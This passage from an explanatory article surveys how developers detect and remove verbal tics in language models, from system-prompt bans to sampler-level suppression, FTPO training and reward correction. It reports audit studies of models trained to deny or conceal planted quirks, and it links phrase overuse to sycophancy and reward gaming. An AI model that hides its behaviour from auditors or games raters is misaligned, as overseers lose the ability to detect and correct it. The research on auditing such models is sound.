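Researchers usually plant a quirk by briefly training a model on one subject, and this narrow training leaves a strong trace in the activations. Commercial post-training mixes many subjects and rewards. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. Researchers also check that a planted behaviour is strong enough to measure, whereas "goblin" may have appeared in only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's answers.

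In one respect, planted quirks are harder to find than accidental ones. AuditBench's models learned to deny their behaviour, but no one trains a model to hide its overuse of "genuinely", and a developer can detect that overuse by counting the word in the model's answers. The success rates in these tests therefore can't be used to estimate how many accidental tics a developer would find.

A better test would reward the model for using a rare word during a full post-training run with the usual mixture of data. Investigators would get the model from before and after training, but wouldn't be told the word. Comparing their success with that of a simple word count would show whether the internal tools add anything.

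### What a model can report about its own habits

The simplest way to look for a quirk is to ask the model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that a copy may answer more openly than the original. They took the 14 AuditBench models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They had each model, the teacher, answer ordinary chat prompts, and trained a fresh Llama 3.3 70B, the student, to match the teacher's word probabilities.

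They then asked each model 50 questions, such as what made it different from other assistants. When they used a system prompt to ask directly about hidden behaviour, the teachers disclosed their quirk in 22% of answers on average, and the students in 65%. With a neutral prompt, the rates were 4% and 16%. The student figures are the highest from any checkpoint, which favours the students somewhat, but Prasanna and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on this choice.

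For some quirks, the students admitted to them more often at first, then less often as training continued. The researchers suggest that the students learned the quirk before they learned to hide it. A developer who tried this would need to question several checkpoints, not just the last.

The quirk can pass to the student without any visible example. The model that became peppier over a conversation could not do so in the training data, because every conversation had only one answer. Its student still described the quirk in more than 80% of answers to the direct prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. The researchers found six training samples, less than 0.02% of the data, that attributed such behaviour to other characters. Removing these and other samples did not lower the students' confession rates.

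In a broader test, they removed every sample that a language model had flagged as showing the quirk. Across the 14 quirks, this did not significantly change confession rates. A developer who filters a habit out of recycled answers may therefore still pass on some of it. But the student and teacher were almost the same model, and the training used LoRA, which favours subliminal learning. Students based on a much smaller Llama admitted the quirks in only 18% of answers, a lower rate than the teachers'.

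The method may also depend on the teacher having learned a description of its own behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues left out models trained on demonstrations because those models rarely described their quirks even before concealment training. Accidental tics resemble the quirks of those models, since a model can learn to write "goblin" from rewards or example answers without ever reading that it has the habit. A model's denial that it overuses a word is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't.

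Admissions can also be false. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agents. Prasanna and colleagues checked for this by training a student on a teacher with no planted quirk. The student's rate of false admissions never exceeded 1.5% for 12 of the 14 quirks, but it reached 16.5% for the other two, self-promotion and trying to form an emotional bond with users. This is apparently because a model pressed to name a hidden goal will produce a plausible one even if it has none.

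A model's answer about which words it overuses is therefore useful mainly as a list of words to count. Claude Code named "genuinely" as a word it might overuse, but only counting the word in its ordinary answers could show whether it did.

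## Removing a quirk and checking that it is gone

A developer can remove the cause of a quirk or stop the model from expressing it. Removing the cause means changing the training data or the reward, so users see no benefit until the next model. An instruction in the system prompt works immediately and can reduce a quirk by more than half, but the quirk may return with different wording. Further training can suppress a quirk almost completely, though some methods make the model's writing worse.

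| Remedy | What it changes | When it takes effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt ban | The instructions the model reads | Immediately | The model may ignore it or switch to a variant |
| Phrase suppression | The choice of the next word | Once the serving software supports it | Slower answers |
| Activation steering | The model's internal activations | Once the developer has found a suitable direction | May alter other behaviour |
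| Further training against the pattern | The weights | After a short training run | Can damage writing or remove legitimate uses |
| Filtering the SFT data | The examples the model imitates | In the next model | Leaves a faulty reward in place |
| Correcting the reward | What training favours | In the next model | Depends on the right diagnosis |

### How far to reduce a habit

Eliminating a quirk entirely is rarely the right goal, because most quirks have legitimate uses. *Artificial Epanorthosis*, named after the classical term for correcting what one has just said, proposes matching the human rate in each genre. The study counted "not X but Y" and its variants in texts by people and by three sizes of Claude. In speeches, Claude used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the rates were 1.3 for Claude and 8.2 for people.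 Essays, journalism and encyclopedia entries showed no clear difference.

Both differences are tentative, because neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres, and the human speeches include some by Jefferson and Lincoln. The counting software is a bigger problem. When two people checked an Italian version of it, 82% of its hits in model text were real corrections, compared with only 17% of its hits in human text. If the English version has the same error rates, and we ignore the cases it misses, the real rates in informal answers would be about 1.1 for Claude and 1.4 for people, so Claude's underuse would almost disappear. In speeches, the gap would grow from twofold to about elevenfold. A developer who wants to match a human rate therefore has to check the human examples by hand.

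### Bans in the system prompt

An instruction banning a quirk adds a few tokens to each conversation, and the developer can withdraw it at any time. *Artificial Epanorthosis* tested one on 72 Italian texts by the three Claude models. The instruction was a single line, with examples, to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern. The pattern's rate fell from 56.9 to 17.2 per 10,000 words in essays and from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches. It also fell by about half in promotional texts, but that could be chance. The two larger models stopped using the pattern altogether, while the smallest used it half as often.

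Breunig (2025) describes such lines as hot-fixes, which developers can drop once they have trained the habit out of the next model. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic dropped a warning against "hackneyed imagery" in poems from the prompt but added a rule against opening with praise. The ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was in the prompt for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) suggests this was presumably because the new model no longer had the habit. By September the ban was in the prompt for another model, Fable 5.1, with the explanation that these words "come off as disingenuous", as Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

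It isn't clear how well the ban worked. In early 2026 users complained that Claude kept using the words despite it, but nobody has published counts with and without the line. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its chat apps, so outsiders could easily get these counts by sending the same questions to one model with the full prompt and with that line removed.

A prompt can also make a model more likely to use the words it contains. Paech, Roush and colleagues warn in *Antislop* (2025) that listing forbidden vocabulary may backfire. The Opus 4.7 prompt that dropped the ban also gained a passage about requests that are "genuinely unanswerable". Willison wonders whether Fable 5.1 will mention axolotls slightly more often because its prompt includes an example about a skateboarding axolotl.

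Prompt rules meant to fix style can also lower performance, as Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code did by 3%. They also need regular revision. Fable 5's prompt prohibited bullet points in reports unless requested, while Fable 5.1's allows lists wherever they improve clarity. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, takes such revisions as evidence that a model's quirks keep changing.

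### Suppressing phrases as the model writes

Serving software can ban particular tokens, but this is crude. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also bans every other word that starts with that token. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns this way, the writing quality of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

Their alternative, the Antislop sampler, waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

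1. The software checks the text for banned phrases after each new token.
2. When it finds one, it goes back to the phrase's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It picks again from the tokens that are still reasonably probable.

This allows legitimate uses of banned phrases. Suppose "tapestry" is banned and a user asks for an essay on tapestries. At one point, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next best candidate has 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the sampler lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.0099. The other candidate is still only about 5% as probable, below the sampler's cutoff of 10%, so the model still writes "tapestry". At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

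At full strength, the software removed all of the banned patterns from Gemma's stories with no loss of quality. It can also handle sentence structures, and it eliminated "not X, but Y" from the output of the small model Qwen3-4B. But with 1,000 banned patterns, the server produced 69% less text in the same time, and with 8,000 it produced 96% less. Banning one verbal tic should slow the server far less, because the software would rarely have to go back.

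A developer can also filter or edit finished answers. *Artificial Epanorthosis* had a model write six versions of each text and kept the one with the fewest corrections, which cut the rate from 59.9 to 20.9. A second pass that rewrote the text affirmatively cut it to zero. Writing six versions takes about six times as much computation as writing one, and writing one version and then rewriting it takes about twice as much.

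### Steering activations

A developer can also subtract a steering vector for the habit from the model's activations while it writes. *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests calculating the vector from the average difference between the model's activations on emphatic sentences and on plain paraphrases of them. Subtracting the vector adds almost no computing time, and the developer can adjust the strength for each request.

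The study didn't test the idea, and the evidence from other behaviours is mixed. OpenAI reduced malicious answers by suppressing a "toxic persona" feature, but steering AuditBench's models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have. A direction for "not X but Y" might also represent emphasis or disagreement, so subtracting it could make the model less likely to correct a user who is wrong.

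### Further training against the pattern

Further training changes which phrasings the model is likely to produce, so later answers take no longer to generate. *Artificial Epanorthosis* used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 797 plainly worded answers. The model's rate of epanorthosis fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, well below the human rate.

The developer can apply LoRA's added parameters at partial strength. In a second test, the quirk's overall rate was 61.4 without them, 23.4 at half strength and 4.7 at full strength. No single setting suited every genre. At three-quarter strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, close to the study's human rate of 12, but the quirk had already disappeared from speeches at half strength. At quarter strength, its rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0. The test used only six prompts, and the study did not measure whether the training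 changed the content of the answers.

An earlier attempt with DPO raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9, but it used fewer examples and fewer added parameters, so DPO itself may not have caused the increase. Paech and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training Gemma on the same pairs with DPO and with their own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO).

Each FTPO example stops just before a banned phrase. It lists the phrase's first token as rejected and several sensible alternatives as preferred. If y_r is the model's score for the rejected token and y_c its score for an alternative, training lowers

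softplus(m − (y_c − y_r))

Softplus is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative inputs and grows with positive ones. Training therefore pushes the alternative's score above the rejected token's, and a separate weight switches the term off once the difference reaches m. One further penalty discourages large changes to these scores, and another discourages any change to the scores of other tokens.

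| Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO did more damage, probably because it kept pushing the scores apart after the alternative already scored higher. The difference is good evidence that the training method matters as much as the examples. But language models judged the quality of the writing, and they may overlook habits they share with Gemma. FTPO was also less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers had to restrict the training to avoid damage and removed only 66% of the patterns.

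### Correcting the data and the reward

Developers can delete the SFT examples that contain the habit, or rewrite them to keep whatever else they teach. For instance, *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests turning "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" into a plain statement that the speaker is a consultant who works on organisational change.

If a reward also favours the habit, clean examples only lower its starting point. To correct the reward, the developer can retrain the reward model on better comparisons or subtract a penalty c from answers that show the habit. In the formula for ideal training, a bonus of δ then multiplies the odds of the word by

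exp((δ − c)/β)

With δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.3 cancels the bonus exactly. A penalty of 0.2 still lets the odds grow 2.7-fold, and one of 0.5 reduces them to about a seventh of their value at the start of training. Because small errors in the penalty have such large effects, removing the cause of the bonus is safer than trying to offset it.

Correcting the reward stops the habit from growing, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The developer also has to resume from a checkpoint that predates the habit or train the model against it. OpenAI has not yet shown how well its corrections worked on the goblin habit.

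### What changed in Claude Opus 5.5

According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) responds to users' complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon. Anthropic says the model "leads with what matters", avoids jargon and follows the user's writing rules. Anthropic doesn't say how it achieved this, so readers can't tell from the release which remedy works.

Arena compared answers by Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 from August and September 2026. The Chinese news site DoNews reports that 10 of 12 measures of style moved in the direction that Arena considers an improvement. Em dashes dropped steeply, semicolons fell from 6.10 to 1.64 per 1,000 words, and the average sentence shrank from 12.14 to 10.03 words. The average answer grew from 453 to 481 words.

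These figures suggest that full stops replaced many of the dashes. A 481-word answer has about nine fewer dashes and semicolons, and its shorter sentences add about eight full stops. This is only a rough match between averages, but it is consistent with the model making the same points in the same order and punctuating them differently.

### When another habit takes its place

Substitution occurs when one marker becomes less frequent and another takes its place. Suppose a model has begun to write "there's a little" before naming a software fault, and the next word is "goblin" with a probability of 60%, "gremlin" with 25%, "fault" with 10% and something else with 5%. If the developer bans "goblin", the other probabilities grow in proportion and "gremlin" rises to 62.5%, so most of these sentences still name a creature.

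A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, describes a quirk that even a broad ban failed to remove. GPT-5.6 kept writing fictional dialogue in which each character seizes on the other's exact words. The user's prompt described this pattern, banned equivalent versions of it, and asked for characters to ignore questions and change the subject instead. GPT-5.2 largely complied. The prompt made the pattern less frequent in GPT-5.6, but the model still wrote replies such as "They want the seventh. Need belongs to another category." The test covered only 19 generations, and the user knew which model had written each one when judging them.

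Developers who check only for well-known markers can miss new ones that have replaced them. Franzen reports that Graphite also tracked 11 familiar signs of AI writing. Together they were 53% less useful for telling Opus 5.5's articles from human ones than they had been for Opus 4, yet the total number of tells fell by only 32%, from 3,746 to 2,548. Contrasts also remain in forms that a search for "not X but Y" would miss, such as "rather than simply", which Opus 5.5 used 32 times as often as the human writers did.

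After any remedy, a developer can check for substitution and side effects as follows:

1. Count the word, its synonyms and related images.
2. Compare the whole vocabulary of the old and new versions, to catch replacements nobody expected.
3. Repeat the count under other system prompts and in other languages.
4. Repeat it in long conversations and long documents.
5. Ask questions that call for the word, to see whether the model can still use it.
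6. Compare the accuracy, content and readability of the answers, without telling the judges which version wrote them.

Testing only in English would have missed much of the problem that *Artificial Epanorthosis* describes. Claude's English essays used epanorthosis 1.3 times as often as human ones, while its Italian essays used it almost five times as often, although the Italian baseline comes from a single author. The length of the test texts also matters. After DPO training on 8,000 patterns, Gemma's score fell by 19% on ordinary stories and by 48% on stories of about 30,000 tokens.

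General tests of ability aren't enough for the last step. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and others in which training models to sound warmer raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points but left standard benchmark scores unchanged. The developer should also test behaviour that the change in style might affect, such as correcting a user's mistake.

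Finding no instances of a word in a sample doesn't prove that the model has stopped using it. If a fraction p of the model's answers contain the word, the chance of not seeing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A thousand answers without the word "goblin" therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000 answers without the word.

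### Whether a harmless quirk is worth removing

Mentioning a goblin in a correct explanation does little harm, and removing the habit takes engineers' time and can make the model worse. Another quirk will probably appear anyway. Ethan Smith, Graphite's chief executive, told Franzen that he saw no steady progress between versions and that each one is "just sort of different". Some users like the creatures, which is presumably why OpenAI published a way to bring them back.

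However, small harms add up when many people read the same phrase every day. People who write without AI can also suffer when readers treat an ordinary feature of prose as a sign of AI. Gregory Druck of Graphite told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide.

A harmless quirk is worth taking seriously because it may reveal a faulty reward. *Artificial Epanorthosis* compares the overuse of "not X but Y" to sycophancy, since in both cases a model may learn to impress raters regardless of content. If a turn of phrase can raise the reward, flattery or false confidence might raise it too, and those are harder to count. A developer who only bans the phrase removes the most visible sign of the faulty reward without fixing the reward itself.

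The possibility that a quirk's cause also produces something harmful is a strong reason to investigate the quirk, but a weaker reason to remove it. Nobody has measured how often verbal tics have such causes, and some quirks have harmless ones. Tulu 3's "I hope it is correct" came from a formatting instruction in its training examples, and finding it revealed nothing about a reward. Comparing rewards for answers with and without a favored word takes little work for a developer that has kept its rollouts, so it makes sense for any habit that grows from version to version. If the reward is sound, the developer can reasonably leave the word alone. If it bans the word in the system prompt, it should keep counting the word in answers written without the ban to see whether training is strengthening the habit.
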